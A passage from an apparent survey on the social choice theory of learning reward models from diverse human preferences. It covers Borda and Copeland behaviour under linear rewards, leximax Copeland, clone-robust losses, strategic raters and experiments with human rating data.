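They study the simplest restricted model, which they call *linear social choice*. Each response y has a list of numerical features x_y, and its reward is a weighted sum of them,

r(y) = θ · x_y,

with the same weights θ for every response. Each person also has their own weights and ranks responses by their own weighted sum. The collective ranking has to come from a single θ, and a ranking is *feasible* if some θ produces it without ties.

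Suppose the only feature in the running example is how religious a reply is, with 0 for B, 1 for A and 2 for C. A negative θ ranks the replies B, A, C, and a positive one ranks them C, A, B. The other four rankings, including Borda's order of A, B, C, are not feasible whatever people prefer, because A's value lies between the other two. The standard fit gives a θ of about −0.58, so it returns B, A, C, which happens to be the majority order.

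More features allow more rankings, but usually far from all of them. With two features, ten responses have at most 90 feasible rankings out of more than 3.6 million. With any number of features, a response whose features are a weighted average of other responses' features can at best tie for the highest reward. This is a problem for using Borda to find compromises, because a compromise may well lie in the middle of the feature space.

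### A unanimous preference reversed

The main theorem of Ge and colleagues concerns feasible rankings that training fails to find. Their construction uses two features and two groups of voters. The first group, 60% of voters, has weights (1, 1), and the second has weights (−1, 0). Responses a, b and c have feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the first group ranks them a, b, c and the second ranks them c, b, a.

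For these three responses alone, the model can produce any rewards, so the unrestricted Borda theorem applies. The standard fit gives a, b and c rewards of about 0.54, 0.27 and 0, which corresponds to θ = (0.27, 0). Because the second weight is exactly zero, the fitted reward ignores the second feature, although the larger group cares about that feature as much as it does about the first.

We then add a slightly shifted copy of each response. All three copies, a′, b′ and c′, move by 0.01 against the first feature. The copy c′ also moves by 0.02 along the second, so it is slightly better than c for both groups.

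| Response | Features | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.542 |
| a′ | (1.99, 1) | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.540 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.283 |
| b′ | (0.99, 1) | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.281 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | **0.01** | **0.01** | **−0.002** |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everybody prefers c′ to c, but the fit, with θ now about (0.26, 0.02), gives c the higher reward. This violates Pareto optimality. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the larger group's ranking agrees with every majority and is feasible, yet the fit doesn't return it. (The published proof uses a smaller shift, under which the larger group would actually prefer c. The shift used here comes from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, which corrects the slip.)

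The model misorders c and c′ because the distances between responses differ in scale. These two are so close together that misordering them adds only 0.001 to the loss, compared with a tie. Turning θ far enough to fix their order would add more loss than it removed, because it would worsen the fit on the comparisons between a, b, c and their copies, where the responses are far apart and the groups disagree.

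Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the length of θ to a budget. If everyone agreed on every comparison, training could keep lengthening θ until it fitted them all almost perfectly, however close together the responses were. When labels conflict, a longer θ also makes the model more confidently wrong about the losing side's labels, so training stops at a moderate length. The most common and most widely separated comparisons then largely determine the direction of θ.

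They show that an explicit limit on the length of θ can have the same effect even with a single voter, so disagreement between voters isn't necessary. For example, a voter with weights (0.1, 1) and responses at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01) slightly prefers the third response to the second. If θ must have length 1, the best fit is about (1, 0.004), which reverses that preference.

Changing the loss function doesn't help much. The theorem covers every strictly convex loss and every convex loss that never falls as the model's error grows, as long as some reward gap gives a lower loss than a tie. These include the Bradley-Terry loss and the common exponential and hinge losses. The theorem doesn't cover Kemeny's rule, because its loss isn't convex, but Ge and colleagues find that this rule can also reverse a unanimous preference when it is restricted to feasible rankings.

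### Why majority directions are not enough

Copeland RLHF minimises the loss on majority labels, which in the linear model restores one of the two lost guarantees, pairwise majority consistency. If the majorities form a feasible ranking, the labels no longer conflict, and scaling up a θ that produces this ranking brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. A single misordered pair would add at least log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss, so the fitted model must follow the majority ranking. In the six-response example, it ranks the responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c.

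Pareto optimality does not hold in general. The difficulty starts when majorities favour a response that the reward model cannot rank first. In an example by Ge and colleagues, responses have three features, which could be warmth, detail and humour. Six responses have a value of 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others. A seventh, M, has 1/4 on all three. Three people each care almost entirely about a different feature, so each ranks the response with a 1 on that feature first and M second. M therefore beats every other response by at least two votes to one. But M's reward is a quarter of the sum of the three feature weights, which is always less than the largest of their absolute values. One of the other six responses has a reward equal to that largest value, so it always ranks above M.

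The second theorem generalises this result. Any rule that must return a linear reward and uses only the winner of each majority contest will sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. The proof uses four features, nine responses and five voters. A compromise response M again beats all the others and again cannot come first, so the rule has to place some response Y above it. Whichever Y the rule places above M, there are five rankings that produce the same majorities and in which all five voters prefer M to Y. The rule still places Y above M for these rankings, because it treats a 5–0 win the same as a 3–2 win.

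Copeland is often criticised for discarding the margins of majorities. This criticism is much more serious in the linear model, because a developer who wants Pareto optimality there has to know which majorities are unanimous.

### Leximax Copeland

Ge and colleagues therefore add the unanimous preferences as constraints. Their rule, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, fills the ranking from the top:

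1. List every pair of responses on which everyone agrees, and compute every response's Copeland score.
2. Take the response with the highest Copeland score and check whether some θ ranks it first while respecting all the unanimous preferences.
3. If no θ does, try the response with the next highest score, and continue until one passes.
4. Fix that response in first place, then fill second place in the same way from the remaining responses, and so on down the ranking.

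Each check is a linear program that looks for a θ with

θ · (x_y − x_z) ≥ 1

for every pair in which y has to rank above z. The choice of 1 is harmless, because doubling θ doubles every gap.

In the example with three features, M has the highest Copeland score, with six wins, but fails the first check because no linear reward can rank it first. The response with five wins passes and takes first place, and M comes second. The final ranking is identical to that of one of the three people. The other two prefer M to the winner.

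Ge and colleagues prove four guarantees for the rule. It satisfies Pareto optimality and, whenever the majority ranking is feasible, pairwise majority consistency. It also satisfies *majority consistency*, meaning that a response that most people rank first comes first. This is always possible because at least one voter's feasible ranking puts that response first. Finally, the rule satisfies *winner monotonicity*, meaning that the winning response still wins if it rises in someone's ranking.

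Leximax Copeland lacks a property similar to the axiom about merging populations in Maskin's defence of Borda. Two groups that separately produce the same ranking can produce a different one when they vote together. Ordinary Copeland has the same defect. In one example with seven options, the same option wins among five voters and among three others, but the runner-up wins among all eight.

The practical limits are more serious. A set of 10,000 responses could require about 50 million linear programs. The rule also requires the majority preference for every pair and a list of every unanimous preference, but a typical dataset has only one label per pair. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this information by sampling, or by fitting a θ to each person's answers and using it to predict their full ranking. Both approaches bring back the prediction errors that can overturn majorities. Finally,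 the guarantees cover only the responses in the ranking. The resulting θ can score a new response, but the score is not guaranteed to respect people's preferences.

### A simulation with no violations and no benefit

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* tests the rule 30 times at each setting on the six responses in the table, with noisy choices and between 5 and 2,000 comparisons per pair. With 2,000 comparisons per pair, the standard fit violates both axioms every time, and leximax Copeland violates neither. More data makes the standard fit worse because its errors come from the model, not a shortage of labels.

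Leximax Copeland preserved Pareto optimality in the simulation, never reversing the unanimous preference for c′ over c even with five labels per pair. This result is partly built in, because the rule enforced that known preference directly. At the simulation's choice sharpness of 50, only about 62% of labels favour c′ over c, so a developer working from the same labels wouldn't have known that the preference was unanimous and should be enforced.

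Its record on majorities is more informative. With 100 or more comparisons per pair, it matched the full majority ranking every time, even though the noise leaves a with only about 52% of the vote against a′. Shared parameters help because any θ that ranks a above b also ranks a above a′, so the clear 60–40 majority for a over b also determines the order of a and a′.

None of this changed what the worst-off group received. Both methods usually ranked response *a* first, which gives the minority a utility of −2. The axiom violation involved the two lowest-ranked responses, which a language model trained strongly on either reward would rarely produce.

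### Principles as voters

Pareto optimality also matters little when there are many raters, because they rarely all agree. If each of 100 raters independently has a 95% chance of preferring one response, all 100 prefer it only 0.6% of the time. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the axiom matters more when the voters are a few written principles. In methods such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model or a person compares responses according to principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model that violates the axiom can then give a higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more harmful than another.

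They model each principle as a direction in the feature space. This assumes that a concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a straight line through a language model's internal features, an approximation researchers have found useful for some concepts.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible reward model doesn't solve the problem in general. Both axioms can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree. Pareto optimality can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, for some finite limit on the size of their weights.

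The proof for polynomials arranges the responses so that one simple function reproduces the rewards an unrestricted fit would choose, but ranks a single pair of nearly identical responses in the wrong order. With enough other responses in the data, no other polynomial of the permitted degree matches those rewards, so the fit must stay close to that function. The construction uses 112 responses for polynomials of degree 10, and the version for a network with ten hidden units uses 1,683.

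### Choosing the comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy get a positive result by changing the data instead. They return to linear rewards and describe each comparison by the difference between the two responses' features. If these differences all have the same length and point in every direction equally often, the standard fit satisfies Pareto optimality, provided that at least two voters have different directions. This holds across the whole feature space, even for responses that nobody compared.

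In two dimensions, the guarantee can be pictured by drawing each voter's weights as an arrow. A reward respects every possible unanimous preference exactly when its own arrow lies between the voters' arrows. In the six-response example, the voters' arrows point at 45 and 180 degrees, and the standard fit's arrow points at about 5 degrees, well outside that range.

With even coverage, one can calculate where the Bradley-Terry fit would point. If t is the winner's reward minus the loser's, the loss splits into two parts:

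log(1 + e^(−t)) = −t/2 + log(e^(t/2) + e^(−t/2)).

The second part is the same whichever response wins. When comparisons cover all directions evenly, it depends only on the length of θ. The first part pulls θ towards the average of the voters' directions, weighted by group size. In the example, this average points at about 87 degrees, inside the fan, and c′ ranks above c as it should.

The same calculation shows why pairwise majority consistency still fails. That axiom would require θ to point at exactly 45 degrees, like the 60% group, and to jump to 180 degrees if the other group grew from 49% to 51% of the population. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that anyone should want this, and averaging does look more sensible when the voters are principles that a developer wants to balance.

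The equal-length condition is easy to meet, because a developer can rescale each difference before computing the loss. Without equal lengths, the guarantee can fail even when the directions are uniform. Covering the directions evenly is much harder, because language models have hundreds or thousands of features and their responses don't differ in every direction. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for imbalances, giving more weight to comparisons in rare directions and collecting more data where necessary. How many comparisons this would take remains an open question.

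### Axioms as constraints

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the features and comparisons as they are. Leximax Copeland assumes that every voter's own ranking is feasible. When real people's rankings aren't, there may be no θ that respects all the unanimous preferences, and the rule then returns nothing. Their alternative gives each response y a personal adjustment e_y, called *slack*:

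r(y) = θ · x_y + e_y.

With enough slack, any ranking is possible. A single linear program finds the smallest total slack for which every majority preference, unanimous or not, holds by a fixed margin. If the majorities contain cycles, the method first orders the responses by how many contests they lose and drops the majorities that conflict with this order. It never drops a unanimous majority. The adjusted rewards satisfy both axioms and rank any Condorcet winner first, so M would win in the example with three features.

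The adjustments exist only for responses in the data, so a deployed model has to use θ alone. A second version of the program therefore adds a penalty whenever θ by itself falls short of the margin. This usually reduces the number of violations but can't eliminate them in general, because the program's list of constraints depends only on the directions of the majorities. If ties are broken consistently, the second theorem of Ge and colleagues applies to the resulting θ, which must therefore sometimes reverse a unanimous preference.

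Nasipuri and colleagues tested the method on 500 sets of rankings at a time. Each set contained five people's rankings of four AI-written statements about a topic for deliberation. A sentence encoder converted each statement into 768 features.

| Pairs that θ puts in the wrong order | Standard linear fit | Second linear program |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous preferences | 2.2% | **0.4%** |
| Other majority preferences | 22.7% | **1.7%** |
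| All of these | 17.5% | **1.4%** |

The improvement is large, and the program was also about four times as fast. But the methods were tested on the same comparisons they were fitted to, and the program directly penalises the errors that the table counts. The result shows that, on this data, linear rewards can respect far more majorities than the standard fit does. It does not show whether they would do so for new statements, which matters more for a reward model.

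### Richer features and hidden cycles

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* argues that richer features, which might fix these failures, also reveal disagreements that coarse features hide. For example, three responses may have win rates that form a cycle, in which each beats the next by two to one. If the model's only feature doesn't distinguish the first response from the third, the model has to give both the same reward, so it predicts a tie where people prefer the third by two to one. A second feature lets the model tell all three apart, but no set of scores can reproduce the cycle.

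The paper splits the model's avoidable loss into two parts. *Embedding loss* comes from treating different responses as the same and shrinks as the features get richer. *Agreement cost* comes from preferences that no single set of scores can match and can grow. In experiments on artificial data and on people's ratings of jokes and types of sushi, their sum was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

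A model with richer features can copy the scores of a model with coarser ones, as long as its final stage can assign any score to any combination of features. Its best achievable loss on the same data therefore can't be higher, so it doesn't follow that a developer should keep the features coarse. In the three-response example, the best predictions are 50–50 for every pair with either set of features. The avoidable loss stays at about 0.057 per comparison, and only its label changes, from embedding loss to agreement cost. If the measured total rises, the cause must be something else, such as imperfect fitting.

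Better features can remove errors caused by the limits of what a reward model can represent, but they don't settle how to combine the groups' preferences. A model that can distinguish every response still has to rank them by Borda, Copeland or some other rule.

The paper also considers a loop in which developers repeatedly retrain the reward model on the language model's latest responses. It proves that the loop can settle only when the reward is constant across those responses. This is because, in the version it analyses, any remaining difference in reward keeps shifting the language model's output. But in ordinary RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the starting model can stop the shift earlier.

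### From small models to large networks

A typical reward model has a linear layer on top of a language model's internal features. Linear social choice describes such a model well if training keeps those features fixed, but developers often train the lower layers too. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their negative results extend to deep networks and transformers of any fixed size, but nobody has proved this yet.

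Even if the conjecture is true, it may matter less than it seems. These theorems fix the model's size first and then construct a dataset on which that model fails, so they don't show that a large model will fail on the dataset a developer has. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that when there are at most d + 1 responses with d features, every ranking is feasible unless the features line up in some special way. Barring such a case, a model with thousands of features can therefore rank four responses to one prompt in any order. The restriction starts to matter when the same weights have to score responses to hundreds of thousands of prompts. Even then, a network large enough to score every training response freely would avoid it, and with enough labels the standard fit would rank those responses by Borda score.

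However, if the score of each training response can move independently of the rest, the training data doesn't determine the score of anything else. Halpern and colleagues note that a preference model has to generalise to unseen responses, unseen prompts and people who never labelled anything. It can do so only if its scores depend on one another, which the unrestricted theorems rule out. So a developer can't assume that a bigger network restores the guarantees where they are most needed.

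The six-response example shows how an error that is negligible on responses in the data can become large on other responses. The fitted rewards of c and c′ differ by only 0.002. If the later training stage uses a penalty weight of 0.1, this changes the odds between them by only about 2%. Suppose the language model later produces a response at (−1, 2), which differs from c in the same direction as c′ but 100 times as far. Both groups prefer this response to c by a full unit of utility. The reward model scores it 0.21 below c, so training multiplies the odds of producing c rather than the new response by about eight.

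Only empirical tests can show whether real reward models make errors like this. Micha (2025), one of Ge's co-authors, suggests in a short summary, also titled *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, that it may be time to reconsider which algorithms developers use when preferences are diverse. In the original paper, however, Ge and colleagues stress that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods. The case for switching to leximax Copeland seems weak for now, because it requires a lot of information and guarantees little about new responses. The case for testing reward models is stronger. A developer could set aside comparisons on which all raters or all principles agree, train on the rest, and count how often the reward model gets the unanimous ones wrong.

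## How compared responses and strategic raters can change the result

Even a reward model that fits its data perfectly learns only from the responses someone chose to compare and the answers raters chose to give. Changing either can change which response wins, even if people's preferences stay the same.

### What a copy does to each rule

If A and B are the only replies in the running example, B leads by 0.6 to 0.4. Adding C gives A another 1.0 and B another 0.6, so A moves ahead, and each copy of C adds the same amounts again. Extra versions of A or B help B instead, because they repeat the direct contest that B wins. The table assumes that two versions of the same reply tie, so each gets half a point.

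| Replies compared | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Borda picks | Copeland picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.4 | **0.6** | B | B |
| A, B, C | **1.4** | 1.2 | A | B |
| A, B, two versions of C | **2.4** | 1.8 | A | B |
| A, four versions of B, C | 2.6 | **2.7** | B | B |
| Four versions of A, B, C | 2.9 | **3.0** | B | B |

A leads whenever versions of C make up more than a fifth of the list, and B leads whenever they make up less.

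Voting theorists call two options *clones* if every voter ranks them next to each other. A and C are clones, although everyone prefers A to C. In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed *independence of clones*, which requires that removing a clone never changes the result, except that the remaining clone may win in its place. Borda fails this test in the running example, because removing C makes A lose. Few well-known rules always pass it. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, names instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule, which compares options by the strongest chain of majorities between them, as rules that pass.

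Copeland isn't on that list. In the welfare section, adding a second copy of Y made Z win because Z beats Y, and copying a response has the same effect in any cycle of three. Copeland ties all three responses in the 40–36–24 cycle, but adding an exact copy of A gives C a second win and makes it the winner, although 40% of people rank it last. Whoever chooses which responses to compare can therefore choose the winner. Ranked pairs would pick A with or without the copy.

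Exact copies also don't affect the maximal lottery. In the same cycle, the two versions of A share its 52%, and B and C keep their 20% and 28%. But Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can change the lottery, however close they are to the original. Suppose A and B tie exactly and the model produces each one half the time. If a slight rewording of A wins 50.1% of the vote against each of them, the lottery always picks the rewording. This matters only near a tie. If B leads A by 60–40, a rewording that shifts the vote by one percentage point does not change the result.

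Delemazure proves that with four or more options, none of the three clone-proof rules withstands near-clones in general, no matter how small the share of voters who rank another option between them. In real votes from Scottish local elections, small deliberating juries and figure-skating judges, however, the closer two candidates were to being perfect clones, the less often removing one of them changed the winner, especially under the clone-proof rules.

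### Near-copies in generated text

Language models often produce almost identical responses, whereas political parties rarely run almost identical candidates. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's output for a given prompt often clusters around a few answers, each of which can appear in many paraphrases, orderings and lengths. The number of versions of an answer that raters see then depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses. Developers can easily merge exact duplicates beforehand, but not near-duplicates.

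How often the starting model produces each response can therefore decide which one wins under Borda. If raters compare random samples, B gets a higher reward than A when 10% of the samples are versions of C, but A gets the higher reward when 30% are. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example in which increasing a third response's share of the samples from just 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. More labels wouldn't help, because each order is correct for the mix of responses being compared.

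This sensitivity is partly defensible. Maskin argues that the options ranked between A and B are evidence of how strongly people feel about the choice between them. But a second paraphrase of C adds no new evidence, and Borda counts it as if it did.

### A loss that discounts near-copies

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt Tideman's idea to reward models. They describe each response by a list of numbers, such as a text embedding, and treat two responses as near-copies if the distance between them is small. They also assume that each person values similar responses similarly. This definition of a clone is stricter than Tideman's, and A and C wouldn't meet it.

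A training method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for any tolerance δ, there is some distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one gives those two responses rewards within δ of each other and changes no existing reward by more than δ. The definition assumes that the data reflect the population's true win rates, since otherwise an extra response might add useful information.

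Standard training fails the test, and the proof uses three groups that make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. Their noisy choices produce a cycle in which response a beats b and b beats c, each with 64% of the vote, while c beats a with 55%. The Borda scores are 1.09 for a, 1.00 for b and 0.91 for c. Adding an exact copy of c raises a's score by 0.45 and b's by 0.64, so b overtakes a by 1.64 to 1.54. The copy is at distance zero from the original but still changes the rewards by a fixed amount, so no ε is small enough for standard training to pass.

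Their remedy is to give each response y a weight w(y), equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other response in the data. A response in a crowded region gets a small weight. The loss then multiplies the term for each pair by both weights,

−w(y) · w(z) · P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

and adds a weighted penalty on large rewards. The fit now ranks responses by their weighted average win rate. A near-copy takes most of its weight from the response it resembles, so the total weight of that region hardly changes. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones.

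Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. After near-copies were added to the data, the topic with the highest average reward under standard training switched from romance to art. Under the weighted loss, the average rewards barely changed. The researchers constructed this case to show the problem, and say it doesn't indicate how common the problem is. Their theory also requires many comparisons of each pair, while a newly generated response may be compared only once. They suggest grouping similar responses first and comparing the groups.

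The weighted loss prevents copies from changing the result, but it doesn't settle what the result should be. In the running example, A wins if C's region covers more than a fifth of the space, and B wins if it covers less. The size of that region depends on the embedding, the distance measure and the boundaries of the space, all of which the developer chooses. An embedding that mainly reflects subject matter might place C far from the others, while one that mainly reflects tone might not. Halpern and colleagues make the same point more generally, noting that the developer no longer has to find duplicates but has to decide when two responses count as close.

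### When some pairs appear more often than others

The Borda result also assumes that raters compare every pair equally often. If the data contain n(y, z) comparisons of y and z, the fitted rewards instead satisfy

Σ n(y, z) · [P(y ≻ z) − σ(r(y) − r(z))] = 0, summed over all other responses z.

The fit thus matches each response's total number of wins, and the pairs that raters compare more often count more toward that total. In the running example, if raters compare A with B twice as often as they compare either with C, A and B get equal rewards. If they compare A with B even more often, B comes first.

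*Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) gives a more extreme dataset, with 100 labels preferring a to b, one preferring b to c and one preferring c to a. With one label per pair, all three responses would tie. With these counts, the Bradley-Terry fit scores a about 4.7 above b and places c exactly halfway between them. The fit contradicts both single labels because this lowers the likelihood much less than predicting the 100 labels badly would.

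Giving more weight to pairs with more labels makes sense if the labels are noisy judgments of one truth, because 100 labels are better evidence than one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the standard loss penalises errors in the predicted win rates in proportion to how often each pair appears. If the Bradley-Terry model is true, some set of rewards predicts every win rate correctly, so with enough data the weights make no difference. When groups disagree and no such rewards exist, the weights affect which errors remain in the fitted model, even though the number of times raters saw a pair doesn't measure what people want.

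A developer can correct for this by giving every pair the same total weight, but the result then depends more on pairs with few labels. Copeland needs no correction as long as each pair has enough labels to establish its majority and the loss counts that majority once. Lopsided sampling can also increase the welfare losses discussed earlier.

### Raters who misreport

Noothigattu and colleagues also prove *monotonicity*: adding one more label for y over z never lowers y's reward relative to any other response and never raises z's. An honest answer therefore never works against the rater's preference, but a strategic rater can also use this property to hurt a rival response by labelling other responses as better.

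Members of group 1 want B, but Borda picks A because they honestly choose A over C when asked to compare the two. Suppose some of them, making up a share s of the population, claim to prefer C to A but still answer truthfully about B. A's score falls to 1.4 − s while B's stays at 1.2, so B wins once s exceeds 20%, which is a third of group 1.

If all of group 1 reports the order B, C, A, group 2 can retaliate by reporting C, A, B. C then wins with a Borda score of 1.4, ahead of B with 1.2 and A with 0.4. Group 2 has avoided its last choice, but everyone prefers A to C.

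The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, shows that changing the voting rule can't remove the problem entirely. It covers any rule that picks a single winner without using chance, lets voters submit any ranking, and gives each of at least three options some way to win. If no voter can ever gain by misreporting under such a rule, the rule must be a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins.

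Strategic raters can manipulate Copeland too, although not in the running example, where Group 2 already votes against B in every contest and can't gain by lying. In the 40–36–24 cycle, if the tie-break favours B, the 24% who rank the responses C, A, B can gain by claiming to prefer A to C. If just over 10% of the population does this, A beats both rivals, and the group gets its second choice instead of its last.

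These manipulations require coordination and a good idea of how other raters will answer. A paid rater who sees a few hundred pairs and never learns the totals probably has neither. An organised campaign among users who rate a chatbot's answers seems a more realistic threat, particularly on political topics. The theorems establish what raters could gain by lying, but they don't estimate how often raters try it.

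### What honest reporting costs

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study RLHF methods that fit a separate reward to each labeller. A method is *strategyproof* if a labeller can never gain by labelling dishonestly. They show that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor the utilitarian version of multi-party RLHF is strategyproof.

In one example, reply a scores 1/2 on each of two features, and reply b scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. The first labeller cares only about the first feature, and the second only about the second. With honest labels, a wins because its total utility is 1, against 0.75 for b. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature as much as the other labeller likes it, their preferences on that feature cancel out and b wins. The first labeller's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's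 falls from 0.5 to 0. In the worst case, a single dishonest labeller can reduce the average utility almost to zero.

Making a method fully strategyproof can also greatly reduce average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case. Their argument uses the dictatorships that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem allows and rules that only ever choose between two fixed options. Suppose there are 100 labellers, and the dictator gets 1 from X and 0.99 from Y, while everyone else gets 0 from X and 1 from Y. The dictator chooses X, which gives an average of 0.01, while Y would give almost 1. Drawing the dictator at random would help here, but that method also has large worst-case losses, as the welfare section showed.

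They therefore settle for approximate protection under extra assumptions. Their method estimates each labeller's feature weights and takes the median for each feature, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. A labeller whose weight is already above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating, but could raise an average that way. The most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels per person, so four times as many labels halve it.

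The method assumes that training can set the average level of each feature independently, which would be hard for a pair such as length and detail. It also approaches the best average utility only if the median weight is close to the average weight. If 60% of labellers have a weight of 0.1 on some feature and 40% have −1, the median is 0.1 and the average is −0.34, so the method would push the feature in the wrong direction. Like majority rule, a median discards information about how strong a minority's preferences are, which here also makes it hard to manipulate.

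In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) ask which ways of combining known linear preferences are strategyproof when a system repeatedly chooses between two options. One is to hold a separate vote on each choice and ignore how strongly people feel. With only two options, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. Another is random dictatorship, in which one person's answer, picked at random, decides the outcome. Lying matters only when the liar's answer is picked, and then it can only give that person a worse outcome.

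They also show that pooled RLHF can amount to random dictatorship. This happens when labellers answer without noise, each of them supplies the same share of the labels for every kind of comparison, and the deployed system chooses between two options with the probabilities that the reward model predicts instead of always taking the higher-scoring one.

The running example shows why that last condition matters. Suppose the system draws two of the three replies at random and picks between them using the fitted probabilities. Each reply then appears in proportion to its Borda score, which gives 47% A, 40% B and 13% C. If a third of group 1 lies about A and C, the mix becomes 40% A, 40% B and 20% C. The liars get less of their second choice and more of their last, so honesty would have served them better. Lying helps only when later training turns a small lead in reward into near-certainty.

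However, leaving the lead unamplified can lower average utility. In the population from the welfare section where nearly everyone is happy with A, always producing A gives an average utility of 0.94, while the honest mix gives about 0.71.

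## What experiments with human preference data show

Researchers designed most of the populations described so far to make voting rules disagree. Fewer experiments use real people's answers, and most of those test something related to the choice between Borda and Copeland rather than comparing the two rules directly.

### Majority labels and averaged labels

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares majority voting with methods that keep disagreement. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five responses to gender-related prompts, using a five-point scale for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings. Each of the 1,761 responses had about three raters, who gave different scores 85% of the time.

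The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways. They used DPO to fine-tune seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' outputs for toxicity. In an earlier check, it had agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity compared with no fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Every rating | **−0.242** |
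| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating for each response | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. It also provided about three times as many training examples, but the extra examples probably aren't the main reason for the difference, because averaging gives only one rating per response and did almost as well. Majority voting did only slightly better than using the first rater's score. With about three raters and five possible scores, many responses may have had no majority score.

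The method for combining ratings mattered more than some differences between groups of raters. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, about half the gap between averaging and majority voting.

However, this isn't a test of Copeland, which needs a majority vote on each pair of responses. The experiment instead used the most common score for each response, which can give a different result. Suppose three raters give one response toxicity scores of 3, 3 and 5, and give another 4, 2 and 4. Going by the most common score, the first response is less toxic, but two of the three raters consider the second less toxic. The experiment also counted lower toxicity as success, regardless of what the raters wanted. It is good evidence that discarding disagreement can lose useful information, but it doesn't show that Borda would beat Copeland.

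### Real rankings of AI-written statements

The section on generalisation described how Nasipuri and colleagues tested their linear program on people's rankings of AI-written statements. The rankings come from a Google DeepMind project that held 2,710 small elections, with five voters and four statements in each. The researchers also repeated the test with fewer than the original 768 features, again using 500 elections at a time:

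| Features | Unanimous preferences reversed: standard fit | Unanimous preferences reversed: program | Other majorities reversed: standard fit | Other majorities reversed: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | **8.3%** | 9.3% | 31.4% | **28.2%** |
| 250 | **6.3%** | 8.0% | 29.7% | **24.7%** |
| 500 | **3.3%** | 5.1% | 26.4% | **16.1%** |
| 768 | 2.2% | **0.4%** | 22.7% | **1.7%** |

With 500 features or fewer, the program reversed more unanimous preferences than the standard fit did, although it was meant to protect them. Its advantage on other majorities also shrank, from 21 percentage points to 3. Much of the original result therefore seems to depend on having enough features to fit nearly every recorded preference, which makes the lack of a test on new statements more worrying.

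These figures don't mean that Borda overrules a quarter of majorities, because the standard fit had to use one set of weights for all 500 topics. If it could score every statement freely, it would return the Borda order for each election, and any remaining reversals of majorities would be due to Borda itself.

### Film rankings and fine-tuned models

Kim and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison on real preferences. They used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons from these rankings and applied several methods to them, including their own proportional method, which has a parameter b. A larger b favours a single winner over proportional shares.

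| Method | Win rate against a random film | Lowest ratio of a film's probability to its share of first places |
|---|---|---|
| Borda (RLHF) | **77.8%** | 0 |
| Maximal lottery | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional, b = 0 | 59.9% | **0.49** |
| Proportional, very large b | **77.8%** | 0 |

A film's win rate against a random film is essentially its Borda score, so Borda was certain to do well on this measure. It is more informative that the other rules did almost as well. With a very large b, the proportional method picks the film whose worst head-to-head result is best, which is always the Condorcet winner if there is one. The method's win rate matched Borda's to four decimal places, so the two rules almost certainly picked the same film. The lottery's win rate was slightly lower, which could be because close contests went the other way in some of the samples.

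The rules differed more in how easily a group could manipulate them. By misreporting its preferences, a group could raise the probability of its favourite film by an average of 6.1 percentage points under Borda, 1.2 under the lottery and 0.09 under the proportional method with b = 1. These results come from a single set of popular films, so they can't show how often the rules would agree on chatbot responses.

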